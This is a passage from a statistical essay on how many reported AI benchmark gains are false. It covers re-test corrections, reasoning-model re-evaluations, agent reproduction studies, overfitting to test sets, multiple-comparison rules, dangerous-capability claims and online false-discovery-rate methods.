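### Correcting the count for weak re-tests

A real gain will sometimes fail the re-test by bad luck, and a false lead will sometimes pass. If F is the share of sampled gains that are false, then:

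share that pass = F · α + (1 − F) · power

Solving for F gives:

F = (power − share that pass) / (power − α)

The table applies this to the example, in which 50 of 100 gains pass at α = 0.05.

| Power of the re-tests | Estimated false share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 36% to 58% |
| 80% | 40% | 27% to 53% |
| 60% | 18% | 1% to 36% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% to 21% |

These intervals are calculated as if the power were known, but it depends on the true gains. Calculating it from the published gains makes it too high, because of the winner's curse. A re-test with a standard error of 1.2 points has 80% power if the true gain is 3 points, as published, but only 51% if it is 2 points. Assuming 80% power when it is really 51% would raise the estimated false share in the example from 2% to 40%. Testing fewer gains with more items each is therefore better.

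The researcher can also set an upper limit on the number of false gains without knowing the power. A system that is no better than its comparator will score lower on fresh items at least half the time, ignoring ties, so the number of false gains is at most about twice the number that reverse. If the comparator scores higher in 15 of the 100 re-tests, at most about 30 of the gains are false.

### Re-testing gains in mathematical reasoning

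In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues re-tested several groups of open models on mathematics problems. One group consisted of nine variants of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Other teams had made these variants by training the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

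Hochlehnert and colleagues ran all models in the same software on the same type of rented hardware, with enough room for long answers and settings tuned for each model. They averaged ten runs on each of three small benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023) and three runs on each of three larger ones.

The controls were necessary because small choices changed the scores a lot. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Running one of the models on different computer clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues also report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs that differ only in the random seed. The 15 is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because random variation in independent answers to 30 questions cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. The largest standard deviation in their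 main results is 9.0 points.

Two of the nine variants were trained mainly to give shorter answers, and neither beat the original model. The other seven had these average leads over it:

| Variant | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Verdict of Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 points | −1.0 points | no significant gain |
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 | 0.4 | no significant gain |
| Open-RS3 | 1.0 | 2.4 | no significant gain |
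| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 1.7 | no significant gain |
| II-Thought | 3.3 | 1.7 | gain did not carry over to 2025 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 | 4.7 | gain did not carry over to 2025 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 8.0 | robust gain |

Researchers who retested seven reported gains counted only one that held up. The team behind the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks.

Some of the verdicts are debatable. FastCuRL scored higher than the original model on all six benchmarks, and its lead on AIME 2025 is about 2.3 times the standard error from run-to-run noise. STILL-3 has a larger lead on AIME 2024 than II-Thought, yet the paper counts only II-Thought's lead as a gain. One of the paper's charts compares the improvements with the spread of the original model's single runs, but an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much. A reader could reasonably count two robust gains.

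If a claim is about competition problems in general, the choice of 30 questions also adds noise. By Wang's rule of thumb for the variance of a difference, a lead on one AIME set has a standard error of about 5 points even after ten runs, so the power to detect a real gain of 6 points is about 30%. If we treat each verdict as one test with that power, the formula estimates that 63% of the gains are false when one of the seven passes and 6% when two pass, so seven re-tests with such low power are not enough to estimate what share of such gains are false.

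The gains shrank on newer questions. The average lead of the seven variants fell from 4.1 points on AIME 2024 to 2.6 on AIME 2025, though six of them were still ahead.

The seven variants are also far from a random sample of AI benchmark gains. All start from the same small model, three come from one team, and Hochlehnert and colleagues could include only models with public weights. The variants share a comparator, so their leads are not independent. The study found better results for models trained on worked solutions from larger models. These improved consistently, including on AIME 2025, where OpenThinker led its comparator by 18.7 points.

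### Re-runs by AI agents

AI agents could make it practical to retest large random samples of claims, but so far many of their failures are better evidence of the agent's limits than of a false claim. *RECLAIM* (2026) had agents try to reproduce results from machine-learning papers. Of 372 attempts with a recorded outcome, 73 succeeded. In many of the others, the agent ran the wrong experiment, measured the wrong model or file, or could not get the software to work.

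*PaperDoctor* (2026) turned claims from papers into plans that an agent could run. For prominent papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, 132 of 167 plans ran, but only 19 of those matched the reported number. For a set of AI-written papers, 13 of the 18 plans that ran did so. (Another 68 plans for those papers never ran, so this is no evidence that AI-written papers are more reliable.)

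Access to the original materials may partly explain why some reproductions succeed and others fail. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), agents reproduced 128 of 305 published claims. They reproduced 15 of the 18 claims for which they found the original materials, but only 39% of the rest. Among failed attempts where both sample sizes were known, 87% used a sample that differed in size from the original by more than 1%.

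All three projects compared the new result with the published one instead of testing a gain on fresh items. This comparison doesn't show whether a gain is real, because a lucky score can be reproducible and one system can still outperform the other even if both scores change. To estimate the share of reported gains that are false with agents, a researcher could include some gains already known to be real. The share of these that the agents confirm would then replace power in the formula, so that it also accounts for the agents' mistakes.

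### New test sets for old benchmarks

Two studies from 2019 found that gains on heavily used benchmarks mostly carried over to new data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labeled images that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures closely, drew images from the same sources, and collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

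Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts:

- **Adaptivity gap:** researchers tuned their models to the old test images.
- **Distribution gap:** the new images are harder on average.
- **Sampling error:** the new set happens to contain harder images by luck. With 10,000 images this is at most about 1 point.

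Recht and colleagues attribute the drops mainly to harder images in the new test sets. The newest models lost the least, although they came after the most tuning to the old images and should have lost the most if that tuning had caused the drops. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell by 2.9 points and an early neural network by 11.0. Each additional point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

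The rankings barely changed, but this is weaker evidence for small gains than for large ones. The CIFAR-10 models ranged from 83% to 98% on the old test set, and their new scores have a margin of error of about 1 point. The overall order could stay much the same even if many of the half-point gains were not real. Among the top ImageNet models, whose old scores differed by only 0.4 points, the first-ranked model fell to third on the new test set and the fourth-ranked one rose to first.

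In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) avoided the problem of harder items by using 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website that splits each competition's test set into a public and a private part. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but their scores on the private part decide the winner. The split is usually random, so a systematic difference between the two scores suggests that competitors tuned their models to the public part.

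Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting to reused test sets, even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions. Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private test scores was mostly within 2 percentage points and as likely to be negative as positive. Of the five with larger differences, one had a split that was not random, and the others had very small test sets or, in one case, data from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

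They chose not to study changes in rank because random noise can reorder competitors with nearly equal scores. They found that public scores were not inflated by much on average. This makes a 5-point gain more credible, but an overstatement of less than 1 point can still account for a half-point gain.

### Why repeated use did little damage

In theory, someone who keeps adjusting a model in response to its test scores can overfit the test set badly. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives two reasons why this happens less in practice. Competing models make similar predictions, so many attempts count as only a few different ones. Researchers also tend to publish only models that clearly beat the previous best, which filters out some that scored well by luck. *The Ladder* (2015) proposes a similar rule for competitions, in which the leaderboard reports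 a new score only if it is well above the previous best.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a third explanation, that successful methods can be described briefly. A few words about, for example, the type of network and the training schedule can specify a good model, but they can contain little detail about particular test items.

In their experiment, one AI agent searched for good models on each of eight datasets, using scores on a validation set as feedback. Another model compressed the winning method into at most 32 tokens (roughly, word fragments). A fresh agent, given only this summary and the training data, then built its own model. At 38 of the 41 points where the first agent had set a new record, the fresh agent came within 5% of the first agent's score or beat it.

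They also ran the search with feedback limited to a single bit, which told the agent only whether its latest model was the best so far. Performance stayed about the same, and limiting the feedback allows a guaranteed margin of error. With 50 attempts and at most seven records, about 14 million patterns of feedback can end in a seventh record. On 5,000 validation examples, covering all of them widens the margin from 2.4 points at the first record to 4.7 at the seventh. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of patterns.

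Agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 records, the validation result was more than 10% better than on untouched data. The fresh agents, working from 128-token summaries, reproduced none of these 38 but 58 of the other 64. A laboratory could use this as an easy test for serious overfitting. However, the 5% tolerance is larger than many reported gains, and the validation sets had thousands of examples, so the results don't rule out false leads of a point or two on a small benchmark.

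Ordinary automated tuning shows a similar pattern. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that choosing settings by validation score did no harm of this kind in about 60% of the runs it analyzed.

### An experiment in which the truth is nearly known

Most re-tests leave some doubt about which gains are real, but Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) removed nearly all of it in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* by setting aside 50,000 examples that no method could use. The task was to predict the type of forest on a plot of land from data such as its elevation and soil. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a prediction program, and a rule determined whether one of them was promoted to replace the current version. Sun and colleagues counted a promotion as false if the new version was no better than the old one on the 50,000 examples.

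They ran each rule 30 times with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples and 30 times with 10,000, reusing the same examples in every round. The last two columns give the final improvement in accuracy over the starting program.

| Rule | False promotions, 2,000 examples | False promotions, 10,000 examples | Gain, 2,000 examples | Gain, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the highest score | 75 of 390 (19%) | 71 of 426 (17%) | 7.04 points | 7.19 points |
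| Test each change at 0.05 | 4 of 193 (2%) | 3 of 243 (1%) | 6.45 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni | 0 of 38 | 0 of 194 | 2.35 | 6.90 |
| REUSE, the method of Sun and colleagues | 0 of 97 | 0 of 177 | 7.02 | 7.19 |

About 2% of the promotions under the 0.05 test were false. This share can differ from 5% because the threshold limits only how often a useless change passes. The 30 runs could have tested as many as 48,000 changes. If a tenth of those had been exactly as good as the current version, and their test results had been independent, about 240 would have passed. Most of the proposed changes were presumably worse than the current version, and such changes rarely pass. When several changes passed, the rule chose the one with the largest lead, which also favored real improvements.

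False promotions did surprisingly little harm. Promoting the highest score led to the most false promotions of the four rules but one of the best final programs, because most mistakes were small and later improvements made up for them. The worst cost 0.89 points. (Even 50,000 examples can't settle the smallest cases. If two versions disagree on 5% of examples, the standard error of the difference is 0.1 points.)

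The Bonferroni correction was too strict for the smaller evaluation set. It divided 0.05 by 1,600 possible comparisons, so a lead had to be about four times its standard error. With 5% disagreement, the required lead is 2 points on 2,000 examples but only 0.9 on 10,000, which explains why the correction had so little effect on the larger set.

REUSE addresses the fact that later proposals depend on earlier results from the same examples. It tells the language model only whether it promoted a change, never the score. For any fixed sequence of such decisions, the next proposal doesn't otherwise depend on the evaluation set, so an ordinary test of it is valid. REUSE then divides the 5% error limit among all possible sequences. Test number t, after p promotions and with K candidates per test, gets:

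δ = 0.05 / [ t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹ ]

Here C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which of the earlier tests led to promotions. Half of δ is used for the test and the other half for a lower limit on the size of the gain. With one candidate per test, the first test requires a p-value of at most 0.006. A fourth test after two promotions requires at most 0.00003, which is about the same as the Bonferroni threshold. If the assumptions hold, the chance of any false promotion in the whole run is at most 5%.

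At 2,000 examples, REUSE gained three times as much as the Bonferroni rule. The main reason seems to be that REUSE first screened its proposals on 20,000 separate development examples and tested only the promising ones on the evaluation set. The way it divides the error limit probably mattered less, since a version that tested a proposal on the evaluation set in every round made only 1.0 promotion per run, fewer than the 1.3 under Bonferroni.

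### Errors that no threshold catches

A stricter threshold protects only against false leads that arise by chance. Contamination, which occurs when benchmark items appear in a model's training data, can also produce a false lead. Suppose two models are equally good at a task, but the new one has memorized the answers to 5% of the benchmark's items. If the other model gets 70% of those items right, the new model leads by 1.5 points. If the two models disagree on 20% of all items, the one-sided p-value for that lead is about 0.23 with 500 items but 0.0004 with 10,000.

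Fresh items reveal contamination if they were written after both models finished training. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can't fully exclude contamination, because an agent that memorized validation data before the experiment could use it without any feedback. One reason they give for doubting this is that their agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model. They suggest checking with newly collected datasets.

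A gain that comes from a weak baseline can reappear on new data if the researcher repeats the original comparison. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of 82 papers that compared the speed of a new method with that of a standard numerical method, 76 claimed that the new method did better. They judged that 60 of the 76 had used an unfair comparison. Some slowed the standard method by running it at a much higher accuracy than the new one, and others chose an inefficient standard method.

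McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. In nine of the ten, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original. Readers could not have detected differences this large from a p-value. McGreivy and Hakim concentrated on highly cited papers and simpler problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The other three cases show that a claim can be true despite a weak baseline.

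Papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements. A larger lead is less likely to be due to chance, but it can also be a sign of a weak baseline.

In language-model papers, a baseline can score too low because it was run with the wrong settings. One paper reported that a Hungarian model, Racka-4B, averaged 45.4 and the general-purpose model Qwen3-4B averaged 45.3. When *Made in Hungary* (2026) repeated the evaluation with corrected settings, Qwen3-4B led by 15.76 points. A researcher who re-tests a gain therefore has to tune the baseline as carefully as the new system.

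## Choosing an error rule for a journal or a laboratory

Any rule for accepting benchmark gains trades false leads against missed gains. Suppose researchers test 1,000 changes to a model, 100 of which bring a real gain, and each test has 80% power at the 0.05 threshold. If the tests are independent, the main rules give roughly these results:

| Rule | False leads accepted | Real gains accepted | Real gains missed | False share | Chance that a claim right at the cutoff is false |
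|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ≤ 0.05 | 45 | 80 | 20 | 36% | 77% |
| p ≤ 0.005 | 4.5 | 46 | 54 | 9% | 25% |
| BH, q = 10% | 4.6 | 47 | 53 | 9% | 25% |
| BH, q = 5% | 1.6 | 33 | 67 | 4.5% | 12% |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 0.05 | 8 | 92 | 0.6% | 1% |

Here the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure at 10% gives almost the same results as a fixed threshold of 0.005, but only because one change in ten works. If half of the changes worked, its cutoff would rise to about 0.04 and BH would accept 385 of the 500 real gains, while the fixed threshold would accept 232.

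A fifth option is to publish each gain with a 95% interval and apply no threshold, leaving readers to decide which gains to believe. Many will look for intervals that exclude zero, which brings back a threshold. The 95% coverage rate is an average over all the intervals and may not hold for the ones readers pick out. If a change has no effect, its true gain is zero, so an interval that excludes zero is wrong.

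The rules also need different information:

| Rule | Guarantee | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| p ≤ 0.05 | a useless change passes at most 5% of the time | a valid p-value that nobody picked from several tries |
| p ≤ 0.005 | a useless change passes at most 0.5% of the time | the same |
| Family-wise control at 5% | at most a 5% chance of any false claim in the family | the number of comparisons, including failures |
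| FDR control at q | an expected false share of at most q in the family | the same, and an assumption about dependence |
| Intervals, no threshold | 95% of all intervals contain the true gain | valid standard errors |

### The dispute over 0.005

According to *Big little lies*, 72 researchers proposed the stricter threshold in response to the many false positives in social science. In *Justify your alpha*, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) agreed that a universal threshold of 0.05 is undesirable but objected to replacing it with another universal threshold.

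Part of the dispute concerned a project that repeated psychology experiments. Of the original findings with p-values below 0.005, 23 of 47 replicated, compared with 11 of 45 findings with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05. Lakens and colleagues replied that the findings with higher p-values may have done worse because researchers who search for a significant result often stop just below 0.05. They also wanted an explanation of why about half of the findings below 0.005 failed to replicate.

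Another objection to the 0.005 threshold concerns its assumption that about one in eleven tested hypotheses is true. Lakens and colleagues asked whether this figure describes the hypotheses of all science, one discipline or one researcher. For AI benchmark gains, the proportion could be very different for a new generation of models than for a small change to a training method.

Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 also requires more data. Lakens and colleagues calculate that a one-sided test needs 88% more to keep 80% power. If two models disagree on 20% of items, detecting a 2-point gain with that power takes about 3,100 independent items at 0.05 and 5,800 at 0.005. Lakens and colleagues also warn that larger studies would leave less money for repeating other people's work.

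The stricter threshold gives some protection against hidden variants. If a laboratory picks the best of 27 independent variants, none of them better than the comparator, the chance of a false gain falls from 75% at 0.05 to 13% at 0.005. *Big little lies* also found in simulations that a stricter threshold substantially reduced the highest false-positive rates from selective analysis.

Lakens and colleagues want researchers to choose and justify a threshold before they collect data, ideally by weighing the consequences of each kind of error. *Statistical significance and its critics* also favors thresholds that suit the context. It objects to the 0.005 proposal because the proposal aims to make p-values match Bayesian measures of evidence, not because the number is lower.

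### When a claim is worth pursuing

Suppose following a false lead costs c and missing a real gain costs b. If a particular claim has probability f of being false, the expected cost of pursuing it is f·c, and the expected cost of ignoring it is (1 − f)·b. Pursuing it is therefore better when:

f < b / (b + c)

If following up a false lead wastes $10,000 and missing a real gain costs $40,000, the laboratory should pursue any claim that is less than 80% likely to be false. The table shows the corresponding p-values for this and other cost ratios in the example with 1,000 changes.

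| Costs | Pursue if f is below | Cutoff for p | False share of all pursued claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 4 times as much as a false lead | 80% | 0.058 | 39% |
| Equal costs | 50% | 0.017 | 19% |
| A false lead costs 9 times as much as a miss | 10% | 0.0013 | 4% |
| A false lead costs 19 times as much as a miss | 5% | 0.0005 | 2% |

The last two columns differ because f is the probability for the claim under consideration, while the FDR is an average that includes much stronger claims. Equal costs justify pursuing a claim only if it is at most 50% likely to be false. If a laboratory with equal costs ran BH with q at 50% in the example, it would accept p-values up to 0.078, and the last claims on its list would be about 85% likely to be false.

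The right cutoff for p also depends on the proportion of changes that work. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the cutoff is 0.017 when one change in ten works and 0.11 when half do. A laboratory with records of past experiments can estimate this proportion and calculate f, Stephens's local false discovery rate, for each claim. A journal usually can't, because it doesn't know how many changes its authors tried.

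### Screening, headlines and a year of papers

A laboratory that screens many training changes can usually tolerate false leads, because it can test the survivors again. In the example, the 0.05 threshold leaves 125 candidates, of which 45 are false. If the laboratory retests only those candidates on fresh items, again at 0.05 and with the same power, 64 real gains and about two false leads remain. With 12.5% more tests, it finds nearly twice as many real gains as BH at 5%, and about 3% of its findings are false. In their experiment testing REUSE, Sun and colleagues also found that lenient promotion rules did little harm when later improvements could make up for mistakes.

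For one headline claim, controlling the FDR adds nothing, since BH on a single comparison is the same as the 0.05 threshold. A headline that the laboratory picks from a table after seeing the results needs a family-wise rule such as Holm's. A false headline can also do much more harm than a missed one, which is a reason to use a limit stricter than 5%.

Errors are harder to control across a journal's yearly output. Readers care what share of the gains claimed in its papers are false, and that share depends on how many of the tested changes work, which the journal would not know. With a threshold of 0.005 and the power in the example, the share is 1% if half of the tested changes work, 9% if one in ten works and 52% if one in a hundred does.

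BH over the whole year would adapt to the proportion, but only if the journal received the failures too. It could get them through registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan before the authors have results. Lakens and colleagues mention this format as a way to evaluate a threshold in advance. If the journal commits to publishing whatever the study finds, it has the complete list BH needs. It would still have to wait until December to decide on January's claims, unless it used a rule for claims that arrive one at a time.

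### Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability

When a laboratory states that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the more serious error is to miss one that exists. If missing a real danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the laboratory should act whenever the danger is more than 1% likely to be real. A correction for multiple comparisons makes misses more likely. If five tests each have 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, a Bonferroni correction reduces the power of each to 56%, so the chance of missing a particular danger rises from 20% to 44%.

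Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), criticizes OpenAI for correcting for multiple comparisons in a study of whether GPT-4 helps people design biological weapons. The study divided the task into five parts. In Chan's account, experts with access to the model did better on all five, and the total improvement was statistically significant. OpenAI instead treated the parts as five separate tests, each with a threshold five times as strict, and reported no significant effect.

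An example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose each of five parts shows an improvement of 1.3 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.097. None passes the 0.05 threshold, even without a correction. If the parts are independent, the total improvement is 2.9 standard errors, and p is 0.002. If the same people do all five parts and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the evidence is weaker, but p is 0.047, still below the threshold.

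A result that is not significant may come from a weak test, and changing the threshold doesn't solve that problem. To claim safety, a laboratory should take "the model is dangerous" as its null hypothesis and have to reject it. Suppose it decides that raising people's success rate by 10 points would be dangerous, and it measures an increase of 5 points with a standard error of 4. The p-value is 0.11 against "no increase" and also 0.11 against "an increase of at least 10 points". Neither is significant, so the data support neither a warning nor a claim of safety.

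A laboratory that wants to say a model lacks all five dangerous capabilities needs no correction for multiple tests if the null hypothesis of each test is that the model has the capability. The laboratory can make the claim only if all five tests reject the null hypothesis at 0.05. If the model does have one of the capabilities, the laboratory can make the false claim only if the test for that capability wrongly rejects, which has a probability of at most 5%.

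### Controlling errors as claims arrive

The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure needs all the p-values at once, but benchmark gains appear throughout the year. Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, point out that research in general has the same problem. Teams around the world test hypotheses without central control, and if the number of true facts is limited, a constant flow of false discoveries will eventually outnumber the true ones.

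The simplest solution is alpha-spending, which starts with an error budget of 0.05 and subtracts the significance level of each test. If every test uses half of what is left, the levels are 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and so on. This controls the family-wise error rate, but later claims have almost no chance of passing.

In 2008 the statisticians Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed alpha-investing, which adds to the budget after each accepted claim. The reasoning is the same as for BH's rising thresholds: a longer list of discoveries can contain more errors without exceeding the limit on their share. The method works as follows:

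1. Start with a small balance.
2. Before seeing the next p-value, choose a level α for which α/(1 − α) is no more than the balance.
3. If the p-value is above α, subtract α/(1 − α) from the balance.
4. If it is at or below α, accept the claim and add a fixed reward.

LORD ("levels based on recent discovery") is a related method by Javanmard and Montanari. Its original form uses a declining list of levels that add up to 0.05 and returns to the top of the list after each accepted claim. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2017) gives further versions. One sets each level by adding a declining share of the starting balance to a declining share of every reward so far. Each test reduces the balance by its level, α, whether or not the claim is accepted.

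In the run below, both methods start with a balance of 0.025, earn 0.025 for each accepted claim and risk half of the balance on each test. With these settings, that version of LORD uses half of the current balance as its level.

| Test | p-value | Alpha-investing level | Accepted? | Balance after | LORD level | Accepted? | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.0123 | yes | 0.050 | 0.0125 | yes | 0.038 |
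| 2 | 0.20 | 0.0244 | no | 0.025 | 0.0188 | no | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0123 | yes | 0.050 | 0.0094 | yes | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.0244 | yes | 0.075 | 0.0172 | yes | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.0361 | no | 0.038 | 0.0211 | no | 0.021 |
| 6 | 0.018 | 0.0184 | yes | 0.063 | 0.0105 | no | 0.011 |

Alpha-investing accepts four claims, the same four that BH would accept at 5% if it had all six p-values. LORD accepts three, and alpha-spending with an initial budget of 0.05 would accept two. Results from one short list do not show which method is better in general. In simulations with 3,000 tests, Javanmard and Montanari found LORD particularly effective when few of the effects were real. Their test levels declined much more slowly than by half each time.

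Foster and Stine proved that alpha-investing controls a modified rate, roughly the expected number of false claims divided by the expected number of accepted claims. Javanmard and Montanari proved that a broad class of such methods, including both in the table, controls the FDR itself. Their result holds if the starting balance and the reward add up to at most 0.05, the p-values of useless changes are independent of all the others, and an additional acceptance never lowers a later level.

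The order of the tests can determine whether a claim passes. If the result with p = 0.20 had come first, LORD would have tested the next one at 0.00625, and the claim with p = 0.012 would have failed. A laboratory's claim could therefore fail because a competitor published a nonsignificant result the week before.

Selective reporting causes a more serious problem, because every reported success adds to the balance and unreported failures subtract nothing from it. After ten easy successes and no reported failures, alpha-investing with these settings would accept a claim with a p-value of 0.12. Under LORD the level could never exceed 0.025, but laboratories would still avoid the penalty for failures they didn't report.

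### What happens when many teams share one dataset

Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, studied how errors accumulate when many teams analyze the same data. In a large public set of brain scans, they tested whether each of 182 measures of behavior was related to the thickness of the brain's outer layer in each of 68 regions. They got two findings when they controlled the FDR over all 12,376 tests together. When they instead treated each measure as a separate paper and controlled the FDR over its 68 tests, they got 44 findings across 30 of these papers. They do not know which findings are true, but most of the additional ones are probably false.

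Thompson and colleagues also applied sequential corrections from one measure to the next. When the measures came in random order, alpha-investing gave an average of 0.48 findings and alpha-spending gave 0.33. When the measures behind the two baseline findings tended to come early, alpha-investing gave 3.54. The low figures result partly from using half of the remaining budget each time, and they note that using it more slowly would leave more for later users.

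Their own proposal, alpha-debt, tests the first claim at 0.05, the second at 0.05/2, the third at 0.05/3 and so on. With the tests in random order, it gave an average of 2.77 findings. Users need to know only how many tests came before theirs, not the results. But the sum of the levels reaches 0.26 after 100 tests and keeps growing, so errors accumulate more slowly but without a limit.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that no method can reward people for sharing data, keep access open and keep the false-positive rate stable at the same time. The same conflict applies to public benchmarks, because anyone can run a model on them in private and nobody can count the attempts.

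### Paying for fresh test items

Aharoni and Rosset (2013), in *Generalized Alpha Investing*, describe a shared database that avoids this problem by keeping its data hidden. A researcher asks the manager to run a test and states the size of effect to look for and the power required. The manager chooses the significance level and requires the researcher to contribute new data in return, which enlarges the database for everyone.

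In the basic version, a payment of c samples buys this level:

level = balance · (1 − qᶜ)

Here q is a constant slightly below 1, not an FDR limit. With q = 0.999 and a balance of 0.05, adding 100 samples allows a test at level 0.0048. The balance falls to 0.045, but the next test can use the 100 new samples. The manager requires the smallest number of samples that gives the requested power.

The database can keep accepting tests because the data needed for a test grow slowly as the significance level becomes stricter. In the benchmark example, detecting a 2-point gain takes 3,100 items at a level of 0.05, 5,800 at 0.005 and 8,500 at 0.0005, so each tenfold reduction adds about 2,700 items. For many common tests, Aharoni and Rosset can therefore guarantee that the amount of new data each test must contribute stays below a fixed limit, however many tests came before.

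They also propose a version that adds to the balance after each discovery and controls Foster and Stine's modified rate instead of the family-wise error rate. In simulations of 100 requests, a tenth of them with real effects, its average cost after 41 tests was less than a third of the basic version's. In a more optimistic version, the price fell to zero after the first discovery and usually stayed there.

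In *The Everlasting Database*, Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues extend the idea to users who choose their queries after seeing earlier answers. They mention overfitting to test sets in machine-learning competitions as one application. Their system charges for each query and uses the money to collect more samples. It stays valid however users choose their queries.

The maintainer of an AI benchmark could use the entry fee to pay experts to write new items. But Javanmard and Montanari point out that Aharoni and Rosset's method assumes old and new samples come from the same distribution. Benchmark writers often make later items harder as models improve. The maintainer would also have to run the comparator on every new item.

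### Who would keep the record

A sequential rule for a whole benchmark requires a record of every test, in order. A laboratory knows only its own tests, and a conference sees only what authors submit. An organization that holds the hidden items and runs all the tests could keep a complete record, because nobody else could run a test.

This organization would only need to count all submissions, including failed ones, and stop laboratories from withdrawing results after seeing them. It would not need a record of the laboratories' private experiments, since those do not affect the validity of a test on hidden items.

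Competing laboratories would have to trust the test's administrator with more than counting submissions. To test a closed model, the administrator must either obtain the model's weights or send the test items to the laboratory's servers, where the laboratory could save them. The administrator would also decide what counts as a separate submission and which comparator to use. Aharoni and Rosset's example involves less rivalry because the researchers study one disease and often already share data. They imagine a consortium on type 2 diabetes that collects genetic data from 500 patients and 500 healthy people, keeps the data hidden and uses it only to check findings from elsewhere.

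Even with a complete record, tests of new models against the same comparator are not independent, because the same chance error in the comparator's score affects them all. Kuang, Gang and Xia (2026), in *SCORE*, warn that shared control groups can invalidate sequential methods based on p-values. Javanmard and Montanari give a version of LORD that allows any dependence between tests, but it lowers the significance levels as the total number of tests grows.

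Kuang and colleagues use e-values instead. At a level of 0.01, a claim needs an e-value of at least 100 to pass, and the test normally uses 0.01 of the error budget. Their method returns half of that if the e-value is 100.5, and all of it at 101 or more. This increases power, but each e-value must still average at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given everything that happened before. Repeated tests against a comparator whose score was low by chance can break that condition too. Drawing a new sample of items for each test would satisfy it but cost more.

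### What journals, conferences and laboratories require

Genetics uses both kinds of rule. Studies of gene activity commonly control the FDR, while studies that search the whole genome for variants linked to a disease use a fixed threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. This is 0.05 divided by a million, about the number of variants such a study tests. Lakens and colleagues therefore describe the low threshold as a correction for multiple comparisons rather than as a stricter standard of evidence. Aharoni and Rosset write that leading journals also require a second, independent dataset for major results, however strong the evidence from the first.

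The *New England Journal of Medicine* tightened its statistical reporting rules in 2019. *The NEJM Issues New Guidelines on Statistical Reporting* (2019), a post on the blog Error Statistics, describes strict requirements to control either the family-wise error rate or the FDR. If a study's plan did not specify a method for multiple comparisons, authors must replace p-values with estimates and 95% intervals, as Harvard Medical School explains. If AI journals copied this rule, a typical table of 15 benchmarks could contain intervals but no claims of significance.

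AI venues have asked for less. In the checklist it introduced in 2021, the NeurIPS conference asked authors whether they reported error bars, but allowed them to answer no. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* judges papers mainly by whether the evidence supports the claims, so reviewers set the standard. In a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Oh writes that venues do not penalize claims that go beyond their evidence, and that existing checklists focus on whether others can reproduce a result rather than on whether a comparison is valid. Oh wants authors to report on checklists how robust their conclusions are, and reviewers to check whether the wording matches the statistics.

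Laboratories do not follow a common error rule. Anthropic published five statistical recommendations in 2024, but none covers multiple comparisons or unreported attempts. Its 2026 results for Claude Fable 5.1 included standard errors for at least one benchmark. Laboratories still seldom disclose in release posts how many comparisons or variants they tried, so readers can apply a 0.05 threshold to some published gains but can rarely apply an FDR procedure.

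### Arguments for and against adopting FDR control

The main argument for FDR control is that a few false gains in a table do little harm to its general conclusion. A family-wise rule would discard many real gains to prevent those errors, and uncorrected testing does not limit the share of claimed gains that are false.

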